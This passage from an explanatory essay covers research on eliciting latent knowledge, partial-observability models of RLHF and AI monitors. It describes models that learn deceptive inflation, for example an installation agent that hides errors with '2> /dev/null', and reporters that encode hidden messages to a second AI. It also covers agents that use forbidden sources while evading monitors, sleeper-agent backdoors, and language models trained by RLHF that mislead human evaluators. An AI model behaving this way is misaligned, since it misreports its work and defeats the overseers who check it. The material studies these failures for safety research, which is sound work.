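The first term is higher for notes that are plausible and short, and the second is higher for notes that predict well. Suppose the notes already predict every pixel from the atoms, and explaining which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond would take another 1,000 bits. Adding that explanation lowers the first term by 1,000 bits and leaves the second unchanged, so the search leaves it out. People can then predict the video very well but still can't tell whether the diamond is in the room.

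### Penalising the wrong reporter

If both reporters fit the labels, developers could add a penalty for complexity, which would favour the direct translator if it is simpler. It might be, because the human simulator needs a description of everything a person believes about the world and how they reason from it, whereas the direct translator only has to locate certain facts in the predictor.

This works as long as the predictor is fairly simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description of human reasoning takes 1 million bits. If the translation from the predictor's terms to human terms takes 100,000 bits, the penalty favours the direct translator. But a more powerful predictor may use less familiar concepts, and the translation could grow to 10 million bits. The description of human reasoning would still take 1 million, because the people haven't changed, so the penalty would now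 favour the human simulator.

Developers could penalise computation instead. The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The same objection applies if the predictor is so large that looking up an answer means combining facts from a huge number of places. However, the human simulator may also need more computation, because predicting what a very thorough observer would conclude can be extremely hard, so the breaker has to assume that the training questions don't require much of this work. Christiano and colleagues considered this a weaker counterexample than the others, and left open whether a clever choice of questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

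"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a further problem with rewarding quick answers. A robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter rewarded for quick answers can say "the diamond is safe" as soon as it knows what people will believe, before it has worked out what the robber does next.

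### The prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that ARC thought the proposal overcame all the counterexamples it had listed so far, not that the proposal solved the problem. ARC then described new counterexamples.

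One popular idea was to reward a reporter when its answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is missing in one of them, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator doesn't. But a dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers then vary for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Proposals of this type received honourable mentions.

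The largest group of prizewinners tried to repair this by requiring the answers to be useful. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and random stories should not help it much. ARC replied that the reporter could use its answers as a code. Whenever people are unsure of a fact, the reporter can choose its answer to pass information to the second AI, whether or not the answer is true. Stripping out odd wording and checking for consistency would make such a code much harder to use. ARC could still imagine cases where the code would work, but acknowledged that these required a further pessimistic assumption.

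Another winning proposal, from Sam Marks, starts with a robber who covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of video. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could penalise such jumps, but they would need to know when two situations are nearly the same, and the predictor's internal state may not show this. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the fact, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

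ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Some may still be useful, because a method that fails for a predictor made of sentences could work for the networks people actually build.

### Checking why the diamond appears

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, instead of training a reporter to say whether the diamond is there.

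The method starts with predictions for situations in which nobody has tampered with anything. In these, the predictor forecasts a steady picture of a diamond from several angles. Researchers look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that pattern. If the predictor models physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms and enters the camera. When the predictor also forecasts a picture of a diamond for a new plan, researchers test whether the same explanation accounts for it.

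Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but now because the robber built something that reflects light in the right way. The usual explanation, that the diamond's atoms stayed in place, would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Noticing that failure is enough to flag the swap, without anyone recognising the robber's method or labelling any case of undetectable tampering.

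The method could raise false alarms about harmless plans that work in new ways, because it flags unusual causes whether or not they are bad. It also relies on the first set of situations being free of tampering. The method was incomplete when ARC described it. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and was devoting about a third of its research to finding one. Another third went to working out how to use explanations to detect unusual causes. Researchers would also need a way to find the explanations in a large network, and ARC thought there was a good chance that no approach, including its own, could do this.

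ARC suggested testing parts of the idea on small problems. In one, researchers train a model to do a task normally but to produce very large numbers when its input contains a hidden trigger. A detector then has to recognise which large numbers come from the trigger. In another, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid watched by two cameras and a pressure plate. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The detector has to distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that put a diamond-coloured rock in front of the cameras. ARC warned that simply training a reporter would probably work on such problems, because there is little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn in such a small world. The problems are useful for testing anomaly detection, but an ordinary reporter's success on them would prove little.

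### Experiments with models that give wrong answers

The experiments on language models face much the same limitation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that researchers had trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. In the most relevant test, they trained a probe only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and applied it to hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. The probe still recovered the truth to a significant extent, even though the model's own answers to those hard questions were wrong.

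This is encouraging, because the probe received no labels for the hard questions, just as the SmartVault's reporter would receive none. A probe that had learned to copy someone who could answer only easy questions should have done badly. But the researchers scored the probe against answers they already knew, so a probe that had learned what a well-informed person would say would have scored just as well as one that reported what the model had inferred. The experiment can't distinguish these two probes, which can give different answers in the SmartVault. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeated the experiment on networks with a different design, describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that carry over to questions whose answers people can't verify.

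*MechELK* (2026) looks for latent knowledge in the internal activity of three open language models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B. Its test material includes 1,200 questions for "quirky" models and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a useful set because models tend to answer its questions by repeating common human falsehoods. However, the main measure is how often the recovered answer matches the known correct one, so better-informed people could have supplied every answer.

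*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies models that hide something they could easily say. The researchers trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then gave another language model various tools and tested whether it could guess the secret. The best tools in every setting were based on prefill attacks, in which someone writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. These attacks need no access to the model's internal activity.

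That is encouraging for cases where a model has learned to deny a fact it can put into words. It may not help with the human simulator. If someone began its reply with "The diamond is actually", it might continue with whatever a person watching the video would believe. Cywiński and colleagues could tell whether a guess was right only because they had planted the secret themselves. Evaluators of the SmartVault would have nothing to compare the answer with.

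*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to go beyond what the evaluators know. Developers train a language model under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is each time. When they deploy the model, they ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The proposal draws on earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find signs of the truth in a network's activity without labels.

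ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. Suppose developers have judgements from evaluators of quality 1 to 10, and ask the model what an evaluator of quality 1,000 would say. If the model has learned that better evaluators come closer to the truth, it may answer truthfully. But it may instead have learned how the people who produced the data behave at each level. No one produced data at level 1,000, so its answer there could be almost anything. Developers could hide levels 8 to 10 during training and test whether the model predicts them. Correct predictions would be real evidence that it can go a little beyond its training, but people can check answers at level 10, so the test doesn't cover the questions the method is meant for, which people can't check.

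### Progress since 2021

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward understanding what makes the problem difficult. Christiano estimated a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem, and perhaps a 50 percent chance of solving the worst case at all.

They made some of this progress. The prize produced a much longer list of ways to train a reporter and of ways each could fail. By the end of the year, ARC had a new approach that didn't depend on training the right reporter, and it remained optimistic about it. But the approach relied on a notion of explanation that ARC had yet to define, and ARC had neither a solution nor a clear account of why one might be impossible. Nearly four years later, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* and *MechELK* were still proposing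 new ways to get models to report what they know. Evaluators still have no established way to tell whether a model's answer about something they cannot check comes from a direct translator or a human simulator.

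## Evaluators who see only part of what happened: a mathematical model

People watching the SmartVault's video have to guess what the video doesn't show, and training rewards the AI according to their guess. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to prove that if RLHF teaches the wrong behaviour in this situation, the AI will look better than it is, sacrifice real performance to look good, or both.

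### What the evaluator infers

A trajectory, s, is everything that happens from start to finish, including the parts the evaluator can't see. Its return, G(s), is how good it really is by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), and several trajectories can produce the same one. The evaluator's belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability they give to trajectory s′ after seeing observation o. They judge what they see by its expected return under that belief:

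G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all trajectories s′

Suppose a log is consistent with two trajectories, one with a return of 1 and the other with a return of −5, and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. The evaluator then infers a return of −2, whichever trajectory actually happened.

The evaluator compares pairs of observations, and the usual RLHF formula links the choices to the inferred returns. But the reward model is trained as if the evaluator saw everything. Enough comparisons determine the difference in inferred return between any two trajectories, so the reward model ends up matching G_obs, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Training then favours the policy with the highest average inferred return, J_obs, but the developers wanted the one with the highest average true return, J.

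The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly which policy the AI was following and reasoned perfectly about it. Such an evaluator could rate the policy correctly on average without observing anything the AI did. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

### Two ways to look better

The evaluator can think too highly of a trajectory or not highly enough:

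Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does, and compare the policy RLHF selects with the truly best one. The selected policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher than the best policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and J are both lower than the best policy's.

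In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained both to Filan with examples from his childhood. If his parents told him to clean the house and he swept the dirt under the couch, that would be deceptive inflation. If he kept carrying his broom through the living room so that they could see him working, that would be overjustification. The detour would waste time and disturb his parents while they were trying to watch television.

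Neither definition requires intent, since the AI could learn either behaviour by trial and error, as the robot hand did. But both compare the AI's policy with the truly best policy. Filan pointed out that if the best policy happened to teach people a lot, an AI that taught them less could count as deceptive. Emmons agreed that another sensible policy might serve as the comparison, but the researchers worried that allowing any choice of policy would make the definition too easy to misuse.

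### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an AI agent installs software on someone's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. The agent has already installed the graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point. It can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add "2> /dev/null" to its command, which discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

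If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5. If the evaluator thinks these are equally likely, it rates the log at the average, −2. A log with a visible failure gets 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating by 2 points, although it makes the true result 1 point worse.

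If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Inferred return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and leaves any error visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The evaluator would be best off if the agent tried and left any error visible, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates the policy by 1.5 points on average.

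If the evaluator were suspicious enough to think that a log mentioning only the drivers had more than a five in six chance of concealing a failure, hiding errors would no longer be an advantage, and RLHF would select the best policy.

But suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so that the agent should stop after installing the drivers:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Inferred return, 50% suspicion | Inferred return, 90% suspicion |
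|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and leaves any error visible | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

With 50 percent suspicion, RLHF again selects the policy that hides errors. With 90 percent, it produces overjustification by selecting a policy that openly tries an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks too much like hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose to stop. Stopping always leaves the suspicious log, whereas an agent that tries and hides its errors leaves that log only when it fails.

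### Paying to show success

In another example, the agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. A failure produces an error message, but a success normally produces no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The agent can turn on "verbose" logging, which prints a long report proving that NumPy is installed, but the evaluator finds the report annoying, which subtracts 1 point.

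Suppose again that half of all attempts succeed. The table counts only points gained after installing Python. "Trust" is the probability the evaluator assigns to NumPy being installed when the log doesn't mention it.

| After installing Python, the agent | True return | Inferred return, 10% trust | Inferred return, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy with normal logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
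| installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it, because stopping without installing NumPy produces the same log as a successful installation and avoids any risk of a visible failure. When trust is below 30 percent, RLHF selects verbose logging, which loses half a point but proves that the work was done. Above 30 percent, it selects the policy that never installs NumPy, because the evaluator will assume NumPy is installed anyway.

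Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training small agents on choices from a simulated evaluator. The CUDA agent switched policies exactly where the theory predicted, and the NumPy agent did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

Filan suggested that overjustification might be partly reassuring, since an AI that shows its work keeps people better informed. Emmons described it as a trade-off between keeping people informed and doing the task well, and said he wouldn't necessarily call it a new danger. People trying to improve the next version of an AI may find the extra information worth losing half a point.

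### Why one of the two must happen

The theorem assumes that the same state always looks the same to the evaluator. It shows that a policy that is best under RLHF but not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that isn't best under RLHF.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or lower average underestimation, which meets the definition of overjustification.

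In the first CUDA table, hiding errors raises the inferred return by 1 and lowers the true return by 0.5, so the gap between them grows by 1.5, all of it from overestimation. In the NumPy example, verbose logging removes 2.25 points of underestimation when the evaluator has little trust. When the evaluator has a lot of trust, stopping adds 4.5 points of overestimation and removes 0.25 points of underestimation, so it counts as both failures. Stopping counts as overjustification even though the agent hasn't shown the evaluator anything, so the formal term covers more than displays that look deliberate.

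The theorem classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong here, but gives no estimate of how often it will do so or how much harm will result. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Emmons suspected that the same tension arises whenever a system maximises how good people believe the world to be, although he told Filan he would want to check the mathematics.

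### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

Part of the problem is that the training system treats a judgement of the log as a judgement of what happened. If developers knew what the evaluator believed after seeing each log, they could correct for this. In the NumPy example, suppose they know that the evaluator has 10 percent trust and rates a log that doesn't mention NumPy at 0.5. They can also infer from the evaluator's choices between unambiguous logs that stopping is worth 0. Then 0.1 times the value of a successful installation must equal 0.5, so success is worth 5. Training on this recovered true return would select normal logging.

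This doesn't always work. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can learn from their choices only that the two values average 10. Both true values are 10, but the evaluator would make the same choices if an ordinary success were worth 0 and a success with error messages discarded were worth 20. A system that learned the second pair of values would discard error messages every time. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the evaluator would give the same answers under either pair.

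Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator, developers can't tell the true return G from

G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. G′ is any change to the returns that can be produced by changing the rewards of individual states and averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. If the only such change is zero, the comparisons determine the returns up to the constant c, which is enough to identify the best policy. Otherwise the remaining uncertainty can be harmless or severe. In one of the paper's examples, some of the returns that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

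The researchers also tested the correction on four versions of the two examples, using a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because, under their theory, the comparisons were not enough to determine the best policy. They also proved that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but the proof covers only cases in which nothing else remains unknown.

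### Beliefs about features

People reading a long log don't assign a probability to every possible history of the computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the software works" or "the agent hid an error". Each trajectory has each feature to some degree. Its return is the sum, over all features, of that degree times how much the evaluator values the feature. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but with the degrees the evaluator believes are present.

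Suppose, with invented numbers, an evaluator cares about two features: working software, worth x, and a hidden failure, worth y. After reading one log, they think there is a 90 percent chance the software works and a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, and they rate the log 8.4. After reading another, they think each has a 50 percent chance, and they rate it 2.

0.9x + 0.1y = 8.4

0.5x + 0.5y = 2

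These equations give x = 10 and y = −6, so developers can learn what the evaluator values even though the evaluator was never sure what had happened. If the evaluator had been 90 percent confident after seeing either log, the two equations would be the same and many pairs of values would fit. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no uncertainty about the return. A model is complete, for example, when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

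The method also works for evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it, because developers can treat the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. But developers need to know both what the evaluator believed and which features were really present. They are unlikely to have a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré allow a substitute model with different features. The substitute is good enough if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model could.

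Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from the internal activity of a large AI model. Researchers can already translate some of this activity into features that people understand, using tools called sparse autoencoders that split it into simpler parts. The proposal is preliminary, and they did not test it. It would work only if the AI's internal features track what really happened and developers can find those features. A similar difficulty arose with the SmartVault's reporter.

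### Withholding information to help

An AI can hide information from an evaluator without working against them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps, although at first only the person knows what those goals are. The paper defines observation interference as giving the person less information than the assistant could have given with an otherwise equivalent action.

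In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and installs one of them. The assistant knows which versions work with the person's other software, but it can't send a message. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If only one of five available versions worked, a person choosing at random would pick it 20 percent of the time from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

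Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what the person knows. If they know the assistant's rule, they can tell from the shorter list, but not from the full one, which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when the person and the assistant both follow the best possible policies, the assistant never needs to withhold information in this wider sense. An assistant that could send unlimited messages without taking up anyone's time or effort wouldn't need to shorten the list either, but in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

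They found two other reasons for an assistant to withhold information. The first is to learn what the person prefers. For example, the assistant could make two similar computers look different and see which one the person picks. The second is that more detail may lead the person to make more mistakes. In one example, a person chooses between a setting worth 0 and a better one worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary says which setting is better, and a long manual also gives its exact value. The model assumes that people make more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, they get about 3.86, because they choose wrongly more often when the difference is only 1.

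An assistant that shares a person's goals may also reveal errors. In another of the paper's examples, logging is off and an installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person's best choice is not to run it, which scores 0. The assistant therefore turns logging on, because the person then runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gains 0.5 points on average.

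An evaluator who notices missing information therefore can't conclude that the AI has bad goals. A rule against leaving anything out would prevent some deception, but it would also forbid the shortened list.

### Training a monitor alongside the agent

If evaluators see too little, developers can have another AI read the rest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, treat this as a game between an agent and a monitor. The agent does a task and earns a reward based on the part of its work that an evaluator would see. The monitor reads the whole record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's answer. If the evidence supports an accusation, the verifier rewards the monitor and penalises the agent. It also penalises the monitor for making false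 accusations and for missing deception.

They prove that the monitor will report honestly and the agent will avoid deception if the verifier is perfect, an honest policy is among the truly best ones, and the penalties outweigh whatever the agent could gain from being misjudged. The verifier can also make some mistakes, as long as they are small enough and the penalties are still large enough after allowing for them. Suppose the verifier should give a correct accusation a score of 1, a correct report of no deception 0, and any other answer −1. A right answer should then score at least 1 point more than a wrong one, so right answers still score higher if the verifier's average score for each answer is always off by less than half a point.

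In practice, the monitor has to name the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence and explain how it supports the accusation. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier judges whether the explanation follows from the quotations. Developers train the monitor faster than the agent so that it can keep up with new ways of avoiding detection.

One test, SearchQA, gave agents questions to answer and access to a forbidden source of correct answers. These are the results for agents based on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model:

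| Training | Correct without the forbidden source | Used the forbidden source |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed monitor that penalises suspected deception | 35.1% | 37.0% |
| The new method without training the monitor | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| The new method | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| The new method with a weaker monitor | 47.8% | 0.0% |

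The last row is encouraging for scalable oversight because the monitor, with 3 billion parameters, was weaker than the 8-billion-parameter agent. Training the monitor also clearly helped. With a fixed monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply once agents found wording that the monitor missed. In a role-playing test where agents had to admit mistakes or bad motives, the new method reduced the deception rate to 7.2 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for the best other method on the same model.

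Without the check on quotations, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's bad answers, and agents used the forbidden source almost every time. With every check in place, the verifier's measured error was within the theorem's limit. But Li and colleagues measured average error, whereas the theorem limits the error on every possible case. An agent might find a rare kind of deception on which the verifier is usually wrong, and the average would barely change.

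The tests were also fairly easy for a monitor. In SearchQA and in a shopping test, deception meant using a tool that the researchers had forbidden. The record showed this use, so the monitor only had to read what the evaluator had not read. It is less clear that a monitor would catch the planner from Christiano's argument, because the planner's change to a configuration file might look harmless even when fully visible.

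### What the model leaves out

The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model sees only part of the evidence but reasons well from it. In the installation examples, the evaluator considers only explanations that fit the log, gives each one a probability and works out the expected return. A real evaluator might instead read "2> /dev/null" in the log without knowing that it discards error messages, and judge the installation as if it weren't there.

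The theorem still applies to this person, because it allows any belief, however mistaken. But the model doesn't explain where the mistaken belief comes from or how it might change.

Emmons told Filan that evaluators' limited understanding was part of his motivation. If a chess program examines ten times as many positions as its opponent, the value of a position that only the program has examined is a bit like a fact that only the program can see. He added that the paper says nothing precise about this.

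The model also assumes that what evaluators see depends only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover an AI that reports on how well its own work went. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that it is growing. They tested their theory only on simulated evaluators, but later experiments have measured how training affects the judgements of real people, who also run out of time and accept persuasive explanations.

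## Question answering and programming: an experiment in which training made errors harder to spot

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that real people can also fall for something like deceptive inflation. After they trained small language models, evaluators approved more of the models' work and accepted more of the wrong answers, although the work was hardly more accurate. Other researchers later found that the training had left out information the models needed, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF.

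### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model received a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average. Both datasets come with correct answers, so the researchers could tell when an evaluator was wrong. For QuALITY, groups of three to five people had decided the correct answers with no time limit.

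Both models had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. The researchers first trained each model to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. The task-specific reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

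Two easy tests approximated a hurried evaluator's judgment fairly well. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two easiest tests predicted an evaluator's verdict (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did (0.63), and better than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

In the main study, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The researchers used 250 questions from each dataset, and no evaluator saw the same question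 twice. They had already dropped people who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, so these evaluators were probably better than average.

### More approval without more correct answers

In all three set-ups, approval rose while correctness barely moved.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
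| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. In the first row, evaluators accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 65 afterwards. Developers relying on these evaluators to filter out wrong answers would have let through 24 more in every 100. The comparison covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on questions that were harder to judge.

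The evaluators' overall error rate in that row reached 58.5 percent, higher than the 50 percent expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

The exact size of these increases is uncertain because the sample included only about 100 questions per set-up that both versions got wrong. If each counts as one independent judgement, the margin of error on a 24-point rise is roughly 13 points either way. But the rise was widespread among evaluators. Error rates went up for 71 percent of them in the first set-up, 76 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third, which had only ten evaluators.

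Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. For questions, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. The trained model also invented evidence, but evaluators found that evidence more convincing. It picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer, argued consistently for one side, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. After training, evaluators more often said they were completely confident that a wrong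 answer was right.

Training changed wrong programs in a similar way. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass every test the evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but looked worse to the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators depended more on their own tests, which were the weakest part of their checking.

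As with the robot hand, this can happen even if the model has no information about evaluators. Programs earned the reward by passing two easy tests, so training favoured programs that handled easy cases, whether or not they handled the rest. Evaluators also happened to check easy cases.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained control models that earned a reward only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. The question-answering model's explanations weren't especially convincing, because nothing had rewarded it for explaining well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. These results suggest that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made errors harder to spot.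 Developers usually can't reward only correct answers on tasks that need human evaluators, because they don't have an answer key.

The researchers then tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3 percent on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. A score of 50 percent is equivalent to guessing, and 100 percent means that the detector rates every flawed program as more suspicious than every sound one. On the model from the main experiment, the detector did little better than guessing, even after the researchers had tried many versions of it.

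One possible reason is that the sleeper agent behaves differently when the trigger is present, so a detector has a distinct internal state to find. A small model that writes a faulty program may have no internal sign that the program is faulty, in which case a reporter like the SmartVault's would have no latent knowledge to report. The experiment doesn't show whether this explanation is right, but it does show that a detector's success on planted flaws is poor evidence that it will find unplanned ones.

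### What the reward model could see

Wen and colleagues described the misleading behaviour as unintended and their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the question-answering model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. They then found two problems in the code.

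First, neither reward model saw the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Second, the model in training saw only a small part of the passage, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent did not. A model that answered all the remaining questions correctly and guessed the others would get only about 56 or 57 percent right. The model therefore had little room to become more accurate, though it could still learn to sound correct.

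They then retrained the model with the general reward model, giving both the full passage. This required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50.

When Chandna and colleagues left the text out again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text alone doesn't explain the decline in the original experiment. The decline also depended on the older model or the older instructions, and they didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

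According to their account, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was intentional, because real supervisors often can't check everything. That is reasonable to study, and an appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without a passage. But the paper's evaluators had the passage, and a developer would not normally train a model to answer questions about a text it mostly can't see. The question-answering results are therefore better evidence of what happens when training rewards only plausibility than of what RLHF usually does.

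The human judgements still show that training for plausibility produced arguments that fooled people who had the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat those judgements, so their critique doesn't show how often people would accept the retrained model's wrong answers. A better training set-up doesn't change the original result, but it could make it matter less. Suppose training reduced wrong answers from 51 to 28 in every 100, as in the corrected version, and the false positive rate still rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Evaluators would then accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 24, even though each error would be harder to spot.

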